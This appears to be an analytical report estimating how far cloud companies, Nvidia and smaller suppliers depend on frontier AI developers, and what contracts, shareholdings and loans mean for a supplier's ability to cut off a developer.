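**Alphabet** had a cloud backlog of more than $460 billion in spring 2026. Anthropic's current minimum would be 26% of that, and the $200 billion in press reports would be 43%. The range is wide because it is unclear how much of the optional TPU capacity Alphabet counts in its backlog. The same ceiling puts Anthropic's share of Alphabet's present revenue below 10%. Alphabet and Amazon also sell Anthropic's models to their own cloud customers, and they would lose those sales too if Anthropic disappeared.

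**CoreWeave** is by far the smallest of the five. It ended 2025 with a backlog of $66.8 billion, 13 times its revenue for the year. OpenAI's contracts, worth up to $22.4 billion, would have made up about a third of that. CoreWeave has since signed large contracts with other customers, including one with Meta worth more than four times CoreWeave's 2025 revenue, so OpenAI's share has probably fallen. But Meta is also a frontier AI developer, so CoreWeave is spreading its risk within the same small group of customers.

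CoreWeave's revenue has been even more concentrated than its backlog. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. It reportedly used some of the machines it rented from CoreWeave to run OpenAI's work. If so, CoreWeave depended on OpenAI more than is apparent from its customer list.

### Do two developers make up 89% of the orders?

In November 2026 the website AIStockWire counted $1.57 trillion in signed contracts and found that OpenAI and Anthropic made up about 89% of them, or $1.4 trillion. But the cloud companies' own filings don't support the conclusion that these two customers make up almost all of their order books.

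Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon reported a combined backlog of $1.92 trillion in their latest accounts, which exceeds the count's total even without Alphabet and CoreWeave. The count must therefore cover only some contracts, presumably the big ones for AI computing, and omit a great deal of ordinary cloud business. Microsoft's backlog from customers other than OpenAI was about $344 billion in December 2025, up 28% from a year earlier.

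AIStockWire's $1.4 trillion total is also hard to reproduce. Anthropic's filing lists $900.9 billion of commitments, and OpenAI's four largest cloud contracts come to about $710 billion. Together that is about $1.61 trillion, more than AIStockWire's total for everyone. AIStockWire probably used lower values for some of these deals or left some out, such as Anthropic's leases. The same Google contract can be worth $121 billion or $271 billion depending on what one includes, so two careful counts could easily differ by several hundred billion dollars.

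A rough alternative is to divide the two developers' total commitments to the five cloud companies by those companies' combined backlog. Using Anthropic's minimums, OpenAI's contracts at the values above and a third of Microsoft's backlog, the commitments come to about $960 billion of $2.45 trillion, or 39%. Using the reported $200 billion for Anthropic's deal with Google raises this to 43%. These shares mix figures from different dates, include some capacity that suppliers have already delivered and omit contracts of unpublished size. Still, about 40% is a much better estimate of the two developers' share of cloud backlogs than 89%.

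The higher figure may be about right for the narrower question of how easily a cloud company could replace one of its giant AI contracts with a single new one. Hardly any customer except the other developer would be willing to sign for $100 billion.

### Who would lose most if one developer vanished

The table ranks the five companies by the share of total revenue that their most important developer pays, or is due to pay, in a year. Microsoft's figure is the share that OpenAI actually contributed in the latest quarter. Each of the other four is the contract's average annual value divided by the company's revenue in its last full year. These four figures indicate the developer's share of revenue once deliveries are under way, but the true shares will be lower by then, especially at CoreWeave, because the suppliers are growing.

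| Supplier | Most important developer | Share of backlog | Yearly payments as a share of company revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | OpenAI | about 45% | about 89% |
| CoreWeave | OpenAI | about 34% | about 80% |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | about 33% | 11% |
| Alphabet | Anthropic | 26–43% | 4–10% |
| Amazon | OpenAI | about 24% | about 2% |

The backlog shares are fairly similar, but the top two are far ahead of the rest in the last column. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon have many other businesses, such as office software, advertising and groceries, so a developer that accounts for a third of the cloud division's order book still accounts for only a modest part of the whole company's business.

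Oracle and CoreWeave could arguably be ranked in the opposite order. Oracle has more to lose in future, but its database and business software would still earn money without OpenAI, and CoreWeave has no comparable business. If OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft, CoreWeave's largest customer in 2024, might also need to rent fewer machines.

Share prices give a rough check on this ranking. On October 8, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, while investors had been assuming about $70 billion. That day, CoreWeave's shares fell by 8%, Oracle's by 6%, AMD's and Broadcom's by 5%, and Nvidia's by 3%. Cape Fear Advisors, which collected these figures, cautions that they show only that the declines followed the report. One day's trading is also weak evidence, but the order of the declines is what one would expect if investors thought CoreWeave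 and Oracle depended most on OpenAI.

Some smaller suppliers are more exposed than any company in the table. Anthropic's agreements with Nscale make up about 43% of Nscale's contracted business and are worth 1,352 times its 2025 revenue. TeraWulf's lease to Anthropic is worth about 113 times TeraWulf's annual revenue. These companies are building for customers they could hardly replace, and losing one could well put them out of business. They are also too small to stop a frontier developer by refusing to supply it, although losing a data centre halfway through construction would hurt the developer.

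Microsoft could comfortably survive without OpenAI. If it had lost the whole $10 billion of revenue and saved nothing on electricity, staff or equipment, its operating income for the September 2026 quarter would have fallen 22%, from $45.9 billion to $35.9 billion. It might also have had to write off the $7.2 billion of unpaid bills. This is close to a worst case, since Microsoft could use some of the freed machines itself or rent them to someone else.

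Microsoft's AI business would look much worse without OpenAI, which provides about 70% of its revenue, according to an analysis of Microsoft's filings covered in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026). Shareholders could absorb the loss, but the executives who run the AI business would lose most of their sales, and they are likely to have a say in any decision to cut OpenAI off.

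## Estimates of how much revenue ends with frontier developers

No supplier publishes its look-through share, the share of its revenue that comes from frontier AI developers either directly or through intermediaries. Public evidence suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for between 10% and 30% of Nvidia's revenue on this measure in the year to October 2026. Adding Google, Meta and SpaceX raises the range to between about 20% and 50%.

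The ranges are wide because OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their hardware. Anthropic, for example, is getting more Nvidia capacity "through cloud providers", according to Nvidia's November 2026 results, reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. Analysts can estimate these indirect sales from developers' computing bills, counts of AI chips or the hyperscalers' capital spending.

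### Developers' computing bills

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from press reports collected in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI's president gave the company's 2026 figure in court testimony, and Anthropic's 2026 figures come from its own accounts.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | about $50 billion planned |
| Anthropic | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion | $5.6 billion in the second quarter, $9.9 billion in the third |

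These bills are a good measure of cloud companies' dependence, but they leave out some computing. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and OpenAI doesn't pay for the machines. Anthropic does pay when Amazon or Google runs its models for their customers. Epoch AI thinks the choice of what to count could change its estimates by 10% to 25%.

A year's cloud rent isn't directly comparable to a year's chip sales. OpenAI's $16.3 billion bill for 2025 equals 7.5% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026, but that is a poor estimate of OpenAI's share of the revenue. A cloud company pays for a chip around the time of delivery and then collects rent on it for years, so some of OpenAI's bill is for chips that Nvidia sold in earlier years. The rent also covers electricity, the building and the cloud company's profit.

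Nvidia's sales depend on how much capacity OpenAI adds. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, which rate a chip by its speed on paper relative to Nvidia's H100. It estimates that OpenAI added about 1.36 million H100-equivalents in 2025. Nvidia had sold over 13 million by the end of that year. If Nvidia's cumulative total tripled during 2025, as the world's total did, it sold about 8.7 million that year. Its data centre revenue was $194 billion, or roughly $22,000 per H100-equivalent.

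At that price, OpenAI's new capacity required about $30 billion of Nvidia equipment, which is 14% of Nvidia's revenue and almost twice OpenAI's rental bill. If OpenAI stopped growing, its rental bill would instead overstate Nvidia's sales for its use, because OpenAI would keep paying rent while Nvidia sold almost nothing to serve it until the chips needed replacing.

Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang said in August 2026 that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout" (Tunguz, *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter*, 2026). If Huang meant OpenAI, a 14% share doesn't support a literal reading of the remark, although OpenAI's plans may have encouraged other companies to order more.

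### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Ownership is a poor measure of how much capacity each AI developer uses, because the hyperscalers rent much of theirs to others and use some of it for tasks such as choosing advertisements. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates each developer's use at that time.

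| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Main chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Nvidia |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's TPU |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPU, Nvidia |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Nvidia, AMD |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Nvidia |

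OpenAI's figure is one of the more reliable ones. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using the mix of chip models Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill gave a very similar result, 1.64 million.

Anthropic's figure relies on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a reason to understate its rival's capacity. But by the memo's figures, Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, while its 2025 bill was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips.

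The figure for DeepMind, Google's AI lab, starts from the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned, of which perhaps 69% were installed and running. Google has said that about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models use 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% of the total. The 35% and 57% are largely guesswork, which is why the range is so wide.

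The five developers' central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million worldwide by then, but new chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. If 16 million were running, OpenAI and Anthropic together used 18% of the world's capacity, and all five developers used 38%. If 12 million were running, the shares were 24% and 51%, although a longer delay would also reduce the estimates for Google and Meta.

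These percentages can't simply be multiplied by Nvidia's revenue, because many of the chips aren't Nvidia's. About three quarters of Google's computing capacity comes from TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*, and Trainium chips probably made up about half of Anthropic's capacity by power. Applying the 38% to Nvidia would therefore overstate its sales to frontier developers. Counting only Nvidia's chips would understate how much TSMC depends on those developers, because it depends on them through TPUs as well as through Nvidia.

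### Allocating the hyperscalers' spending

Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. Nvidia's data centre revenue over the four quarters to October 2026 was $334 billion, so about two thirds of the money went elsewhere, such as to buildings, power equipment and other companies' chips. To avoid separating out these costs, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's revenue rather than from capital spending. It divides this revenue among the hyperscalers using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. After this check, it raised its estimate of Meta's recent share of Nvidia's sales.

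The next step is to estimate how much of each hyperscaler's share is for frontier AI. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, which includes the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Most of its AI chips could still have gone to frontier AI, because some of the core business's spending may not have been on AI. Suppose 70% of capital spending was on AI and 51% was for the core business. If the 30% that wasn't on AI was all for the core business, recommendation systems would account for only 21% of the total, or 30% of the AI spending, and the other 70% of the AI spending could go to frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's frontier lab used between a third and 80% of the company's AI computing in 2025.

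Nvidia's accounts also make it considerably more likely that the unnamed company it moved into its Hyperscale category is SpaceX. Subtracting Nvidia's old quarterly figures from the revised ones shows that the company bought $0.2 billion of products in the quarter to April 2024, then $2.8 billion and $2.2 billion in the next two quarters. This matches when xAI was building its first large data centre, Colossus 1, where the first 100,000 Nvidia chips were running by September 2024 and another 100,000 by about February 2025.

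The unnamed company bought $18.1 billion of products in the year to January 2026, or 8.4% of Nvidia's revenue. Benzinga (2026) reported that the investor Gene Munster estimates SpaceX's share of revenue at about 3% for the April 2026 quarter and 5% for the July quarter. The unnamed company's share in the April quarter was 6%, so either Munster's estimate is too low or the company isn't SpaceX.

All these methods can count the same dollar more than once. Suppose a developer pays a cloud company $100, the cloud company spends $50 of it on Nvidia chips, and Nvidia pays TSMC $10 to make them. Each supplier depends on the developer for the amount it receives, but adding the three amounts would count $100 of spending as $160. Similarly, if SpaceX buys a chip and rents it to Anthropic, the chip sale should be counted under only one of them.

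### A worked estimate for Nvidia

This estimate covers the four quarters to October 2026, when Nvidia's revenue was $362 billion. If chips take about three months to install, the equipment sold in that period provided most of the capacity that developers added during calendar 2026. The calculation converts the 2026 rise in each developer's yearly bill into Nvidia equipment.

**OpenAI's bill.** OpenAI spent $16.3 billion in 2025 and planned to spend $50 billion in 2026, 3.07 times as much. If spending grew at a constant percentage rate, its annual rate at the start of 2026 was

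50 × ln(3.07) ÷ (3.07 − 1) ≈ $27 billion.

If the bill grew at the same percentage rate through 2026, its annual rate would rise by $56 billion to $83 billion. If it instead grew by the same number of dollars each month, the annual rate would rise by $46 billion to $73 billion by the end of the year.

Anthropic spent about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $9.9 billion in the third, so its annualized spending rose by about $28 billion. The low case assumes no growth after the third quarter. The high case assumes that spending grows by as many dollars in the fourth quarter as it did in the third, which would bring the annualized rise since the first quarter to $45 billion.

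**Nvidia's share.** OpenAI has mostly used Nvidia chips but has also signed deals for AMD's, Amazon's and Broadcom's. The estimate assumes that Nvidia supplies between 80% and 100% of OpenAI's new capacity. For Anthropic, it assumes between 25% and 50%. The lower figure would be Nvidia's share at the end of 2025 if Nvidia chips and TPUs evenly split the capacity that Trainium didn't supply. The upper figure is higher because Anthropic has added several suppliers that use Nvidia chips.

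**Equipment per dollar of rent.** At the start of 2026, OpenAI was paying about $15,600 a year for each H100-equivalent, and Nvidia had been earning about $22,000 for each one it sold. An extra dollar of yearly rent therefore required about $1.40 of Nvidia equipment. In the low case, better chips reduce the purchase price of the same computing capacity to $17,000, and renting it costs $20,000 a year because rents rose by about 30% in 2026. An extra dollar of yearly rent then requires $0.85 of equipment.

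| | Low case | High case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in OpenAI's yearly bill | $46 billion | $56 billion |
| Nvidia's part of it | 80% | 100% |
| Rise in Anthropic's yearly bill | $28 billion | $45 billion |
| Nvidia's part of it | 25% | 50% |
| Nvidia equipment per extra dollar of rent | $0.85 | $1.40 |
| Nvidia sales for OpenAI | $31 billion | $78 billion |
| Nvidia sales for Anthropic | $6 billion | $32 billion |
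| Both, as a share of Nvidia's revenue | 10% | 30% |

The last conversion matters most. Using $0.85 in the high case would reduce its result from 30% to 18%.

The high figure for Anthropic is probably too high. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second site, but Nvidia had sold the Colossus 1 chips long before. SpaceX also appears to charge high prices, so a large increase in spending adds relatively few chips. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, or roughly $4.50 an hour for each H100-equivalent, by Epoch AI's count of their capacity. A survey in August 2025 found prices of $1.30 to $1.60 an hour for three-year rentals.

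### Adding Google, Meta and SpaceX

A broad definition of frontier developers includes the three that also own large data centres. Meta owned about 14% of the Nvidia computing capacity sold by the end of 2025, and Google owned about 9%. The estimate assumes that they bought the same shares of Nvidia's data centre products over the following year. It includes 33% to 80% of Meta's purchases as frontier AI, and 0% to 46% of Google's. Google's low figure is zero because DeepMind could run entirely on TPUs, and the high figure is DeepMind's estimated share of all Google's AI computing.

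The low figure for SpaceX is the average of Munster's two estimates. The high figure assumes SpaceX is the unnamed company and kept buying about $5 billion of Nvidia's products each quarter after April.

| Share of Nvidia's revenue | Low case | High case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 10% | 30% |
| SpaceX | 4% | 7% |
| Meta | 4% | 10% |
| Google | 0% | 4% |
| All five | 18% | 51% |

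The high total requires every assumption to err in the same direction, and it may count some of SpaceX's chips twice. The chip counts offer a rough check on the ranges above. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were using about 20% of running Nvidia capacity, and all five developers about 35%. Both figures are close to the middle of their ranges, although they cover all chips in use rather than one year's sales.

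Under either definition, frontier developers account for at least a tenth of Nvidia's revenue, and other users probably account for more than half. Even in the high case, OpenAI accounts for about 22%, so Nvidia could survive losing any one developer.

The developers' share of the world's AI computing is also growing under both definitions. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic together grew about fivefold in 2025, and that of all five developers about fourfold, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled. The 2024 figures for Google and Meta are rough, but OpenAI's growth is well documented. Epoch AI calculates that if two developers start with 20% of the world's capacity and grow a third faster than the total, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Chip production would eventually limit growth that fast.

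The definition matters more for what a refusal would involve. Cloud companies own most of the Nvidia chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so Nvidia could hardly refuse either developer without those companies' help. Google and Meta buy their own chips, so Nvidia could refuse them directly, but it would also lose sales of the chips they buy for advertising systems and cloud customers. Refusing both would cost Nvidia about 22% of its revenue, although their frontier labs account for only 4% to 14%.

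## What contracts, shareholdings and loans bind suppliers to

A supplier that cuts off a developer loses sales, and may also be sued for breach of contract and lose money it has invested in the developer or lent to it. A government order to stop supplying the developer usually protects the supplier from such a lawsuit. A supplier that acts on its own judgement takes a bigger legal risk unless its contract lets it leave freely, as SpaceX's contract with Anthropic will from early 2027. Investments and loans mostly make refusing more expensive, but they can also give a supplier early information about what a developer is doing.

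### When a supplier may lawfully stop

The Uniform Commercial Code governs sales of goods in almost every US state. Under section 2-615, a seller that fails to deliver because it is obeying a government order in good faith has normally not breached its contract, even if the order "later proves to be invalid". Nvidia could therefore stop shipping chips under an order of doubtful legality before a court had ruled on it. The code does not cover rented computing, but American courts apply a similar principle to other contracts, so a cloud company would probably be protected too. A government request, however strongly worded, does not give a supplier this protection.

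Without an order, the supplier needs a contractual right to suspend a customer. Amazon's standard cloud agreement lets it suspend a customer immediately if the customer's use poses a security risk, could be unlawful or could expose Amazon or anyone else to liability. Under Google's standard terms, a customer that breaks the acceptable use policy has 24 hours to fix the problem before Google may suspend it. Google can also suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably believes the law requires this.

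These terms cover misuse more clearly than they cover dangerous models. If a developer used rented machines to break into a power company's network, either cloud company could suspend it. If the developer trained a model that outside experts considered too dangerous to exist, it might not have broken any law or Google rule. Amazon could argue that such a model might expose someone to liability, but the developer would dispute that. Customers as large as OpenAI and Anthropic negotiate their own contracts, so the standard terms are only a rough guide to what their suppliers may do.

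The minimum payments in these contracts don't protect a supplier that stops without a valid reason. Anthropic's $110.0 billion minimum protects Amazon if Anthropic decides to buy less, but Amazon could not ordinarily charge for capacity it refused to provide. Under Amazon's standard terms, either side can end the contract if the other leaves a serious breach uncorrected for 30 days. If the same rule applied to Anthropic's contract, Anthropic could respond to an unjustified cutoff by cancelling the rest of its commitment and suing.

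If Amazon refused to supply Anthropic, the lawsuit might cost it less than the lost contract. Amazon's standard agreement limits most claims to what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months. Anthropic's minimum spending averages $11.0 billion a year, so a similar limit would be about 6% of Amazon's revenue in a typical quarter. Anthropic could also ask a court to order Amazon to restore the service, which would end the refusal, though courts usually prefer to award money.

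Under the standard terms, a suspended customer still has to pay the fees it incurs. If Amazon had a valid ground for suspension, it might therefore be able to refuse to run Anthropic's models and still hold Anthropic to its minimum. A great deal of money would then depend on whether the suspension was justified.

### SpaceX's way out of the Anthropic deal

SpaceX will soon be much freer to leave. Either SpaceX or Anthropic can end each of their two main agreements with 90 days' notice after an initial period. That period ends in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compared the two companies' filings. The earliest possible exits are therefore around April 2027 for the first agreement and the end of May 2027 for the second.

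The initial period has become longer as the deal has grown. A passage from SpaceX's draft prospectus of May 2026, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), mentioned the 90-day notice but no initial period. The final prospectus in June had an initial period of three months and a price of $1.25 billion a month. By October, the agreed price had risen to about $3.1 billion a month, which applies once SpaceX delivers all the capacity.

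SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that either side could use the 90-day exit from its deal with Anthropic "without adverse contractual consequences". SpaceX would not need to give a reason, so it could leave because it considered Anthropic's AI dangerous, because a government asked it to, or because it wanted the machines for its own Grok models. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the company had asked for the short term because "we might need the compute back at some point", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

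Soon after the deal was announced in May, Musk also claimed that SpaceX could take back its computing capacity if a customer's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity" (post reproduced by Willison). Fortune (2026) called this a "kill-switch clause" but noted that it was missing from the press release and might not be in the contract. Euronews (2026) also found no confirmation that the contract included it. SpaceX argued to the SEC that it did not have to publish the agreements, so outsiders cannot easily check.

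If the clause exists, it would mainly affect timing, because it might let SpaceX act before the initial periods end and without 90 days' notice. Someone would also have to decide what counts as harming humanity, and Willison guessed that it would be Musk. Since Musk also controls a competing developer, Anthropic would have good reason to challenge his decision in court.

SpaceX would lose a lot of revenue if it stopped supplying Anthropic, even if it owed Anthropic nothing. One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, provided $5.0 billion of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or 34.5%. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter. If SpaceX's other revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, that would be about half of its total revenue.

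SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers because computing power for frontier AI was scarce. It had a reason to play down its dependence, because the SEC requires companies to publish contracts on which their business substantially depends. A new customer might also pay less. Under the June terms, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips, or roughly $5.30 per chip per hour. That is high even for a mix that includes newer chips, judging by what other customers have paid for three-year rentals.

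### Contracts for capacity that does not exist yet

Many of Anthropic's contracts are for unfinished data centres. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $213.8 billion, or 24%, of the $895.4 billion in commitments Anthropic reported on November 2 either comes with termination rights or depends on conditions that must be met before service starts. These conditions include the supplier securing financing, buildings or regulatory approval. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the neocloud Lambda ends if Lambda does not secure the lease for its facility.

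These conditions give banks, landlords and regulators a chance to stop a project that the supplier wants to finish. Nscale, for instance, has promised Anthropic that it will use its "best efforts" to obtain financing. If banks refused to lend because they considered Anthropic's work dangerous, Nscale could probably miss the delivery without breaching its contract. It would risk breaching it if it deliberately failed to look for a loan.

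Blocking these projects could slow Anthropic's growth in 2028 and later but would hardly affect the models it runs today, because only about $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion is due in the year to September 2027.

The public knows less about OpenAI's contracts. Microsoft and Amazon announced the size of their agreements with OpenAI but did not say when either company could suspend service or leave. Anthropic had to describe its obligations before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and OpenAI had not gone public by then. Whether Oracle could lawfully cut off OpenAI, and with how much notice, may matter more than any clause in Anthropic's contracts, because no other large supplier depends so heavily on a single developer.

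### Shares in the developers

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google has invested in Anthropic. The table lists the largest publicly known investments.

| Supplier | In Anthropic | In OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | about $13 billion, with an option on $5 billion more | up to $50 billion, announced in February 2026 |
| Google | about 14% of the company in early 2025 | none known |
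| Microsoft | up to $5 billion | about 27% of the company in October 2025 |
| Nvidia | up to $10 billion | $30 billion, announced in February 2026 |

The OpenAI figures come from company announcements, and Google's 14% comes from court documents obtained by The New York Times. Microsoft and Nvidia promised their investments in Anthropic in November 2025, when Anthropic also agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

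Amazon has tied part of its financing of Anthropic to the computing capacity it sells the company. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic between 2023 and 2025, through notes that are now converting into non-voting shares. In April 2026 Amazon announced another $5 billion, with up to $20 billion more to follow if the companies met certain milestones. The $20 billion probably consists of a $15 billion credit facility and a $5 billion option. Anthropic can draw on the credit facility only as Amazon delivers computing capacity, so if Amazon stopped delivering, it would also be withholding part of the financing it had promised.

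Microsoft's shares in OpenAI may discourage it from cutting off the company more than the lost sales would. Microsoft valued its 27% stake at about $135 billion in October 2025, and it now receives about $10 billion a quarter from OpenAI. If a cutoff halved OpenAI's value from that October level, Microsoft would lose about $67 billion on its shares, compared with about $40 billion in lost revenue over a year.

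Nvidia's $10 billion investment in Anthropic equals only about two weeks of Nvidia's operating income in the July 2026 quarter. Nvidia's whole portfolio matters more. At the end of that quarter, it held $93.9 billion of shares in other companies, up from $35.1 billion six months earlier. AI developers and neoclouds account for much of the money, but Nvidia also owns shares in companies such as the chipmaker Intel. Tunguz put the total at $101 billion and described it as equity in Nvidia's own customers, which is too broad.

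In the first half of its financial year, Nvidia made $23.7 billion from gains on shares it holds in other companies, which was 17% of its profit before tax. If it refused to supply one large developer and investors took that as a sign of trouble for the whole industry, Nvidia could lose money on many of its investments at once. It would face much the same risk if a government ordered it to refuse.

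Chip suppliers sometimes offer a customer shares in themselves to win its orders. In October 2025 AMD granted OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each. OpenAI earns the right in stages as it buys more AMD chips and AMD's share price rises. If AMD refused to supply OpenAI, it would not have to issue the remaining shares, but it would lose the orders.

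### Broadcom's loan and guarantee

Broadcom has taken on more financial risk for Anthropic than any other supplier whose terms are public. Forlini reported that Anthropic's prospectus listed $42 billion of potential financing from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Anthropic may borrow less than these maximums.

Broadcom has also guaranteed debt that paid for chips Anthropic uses. A separate company set up for the purpose borrowed about $35 billion, bought Google's TPU chips and leased them to Anthropic. The debt therefore appears in that company's accounts rather than Anthropic's, as Cape Fear Advisors explained in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*. If Anthropic stops paying rent and the company can't repay its lenders, Broadcom may have to pay up to $29 billion, almost half its revenue in its 2025 financial year. According to Forkast, the lenders rely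 on Broadcom's credit rating rather than Anthropic's, so investors who would hesitate to lend to a young AI company can still finance its chips.

The guarantee gives Broadcom a strong interest in keeping the chips running. If someone switched them off and Anthropic stopped paying rent, Broadcom could have to cover most of the debt. Refusing to sell Anthropic new chips would be less risky for Broadcom, because Anthropic could still earn the rent using the old ones. The refusal could still hurt Broadcom if it slowed Anthropic's growth and eventually left Anthropic unable to pay.

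Broadcom may be able to withhold its loan to Anthropic or attach conditions before Anthropic borrows the money, if the agreement allows it. After that, Broadcom needs Anthropic to stay in business long enough to repay. A lender that wants to influence a developer's safety work would therefore do better to set its conditions before it hands over the money. The same is true of Amazon's credit facility and the $20 billion from Google.

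### Nvidia's unpaid invoices

Nvidia lets companies with investment-grade credit ratings, meaning that rating agencies consider them unlikely to default, defer payment for 90 days to a year. These customers can install the chips and start earning money from them before paying Nvidia.

Customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion in unpaid invoices at the end of July 2026, up from $38.5 billion in January. 龙 reported that five of them owed 70% of the July total, which is about $44 billion, or nearly $9 billion each on average. In January, three customers owed 56%, or about $22 billion.

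Tunguz calculated that Nvidia's average wait for payment rose from 45 days to 60 in one quarter, after eight quarters between 43 and 46. At the old pace, customers would have owed Nvidia about $48 billion in July, and the extra 15 days added roughly $15 billion to that. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, attributed the increase to longer payment terms on large agreements with certain investment-grade customers.

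Paying after delivery gives a customer some leverage if Nvidia later refuses to supply it. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a buyer that notifies the seller can deduct losses caused by the seller's breach from what it still owes under the same contract. A customer that owed Nvidia $9 billion could try to keep part of that money while the two companies argued in court. If it had paid on delivery, it would have to sue Nvidia to recover its losses. If a government order made Nvidia stop deliveries, the customer would generally have nothing to deduct, because a seller that obeys such an order has generally not breached its contract.

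The five customers are probably hyperscalers, Meta or server assemblers such as Dell, rather than OpenAI or Anthropic, which rent most of their hardware. The invoices therefore give Nvidia little reason to keep supplying a developer that rents, but could give it a reason to keep supplying Meta or Google. An assembler could also owe Nvidia for servers that it was no longer allowed to sell to a developer.

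Investors have worried that Nvidia props up its sales by investing in customers and giving them time to pay. In November 2026, news organisations reported that the SEC was investigating Nvidia's accounting, but there is no public evidence that the investigation concerns customer financing. According to Dina (2026), in *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008*, neither Reuters nor The New York Times could establish which accounting issues the SEC was examining. Both pointed to a change in how Nvidia reports sales by country. Nvidia began to sort customers by where they are headquartered rather than by billing address, and Singapore disappeared from the list.

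That change attracted attention because US authorities have investigated a Singapore company, Megaspeed, over suspected shipments of restricted AI chips to China. Even this link is uncertain, according to The New Indian Express's *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC was also looking at whether Nvidia's disclosures had misled investors, which could include disclosures about payment terms. The investigation is at an early stage and may end without charges.

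Some of Nvidia's agreements with its own suppliers may be unwritten. In November, just after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, Musk wrote that many of them "were a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”*). Musk gave no evidence, and Nvidia's reported $390 billion of supply commitments suggests that much is in writing. But if he was even partly right, some suppliers would be freer to stop supplying Nvidia than its accounts suggest, because American courts rarely enforce unwritten agreements for large sales of goods.

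### Does owning part of a developer make refusal less likely?

Owning shares in a developer probably makes a supplier less willing to cut it off, because the supplier would lose money on its shares as well as losing sales. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which had invested in Anthropic, continued to work with it during its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. Their investments may have influenced that decision, but they also had sales to protect.

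Investors may also gain information and influence that an ordinary supplier lacks. A US Federal Trade Commission staff report published in January 2025 examined this in Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and in Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using information the agency had ordered the companies to provide. The cloud companies had received large stakes and, in some cases, a share of the developer's revenue. The developers had agreed to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. An investor that stopped serving its partner would therefore lose sales that its investment had helped to create.

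The FTC's staff also found that the cloud companies had gained varying rights to be consulted and to exercise some control, and access to sensitive technical and business information. The staff worried that this could harm competition. The same access could help safety, because an investor might learn that a model was dangerous months before the public did and could press the developer privately before considering cutting off its supply. The partnerships have since changed. In October 2025, for example, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to provide OpenAI's new computing capacity.

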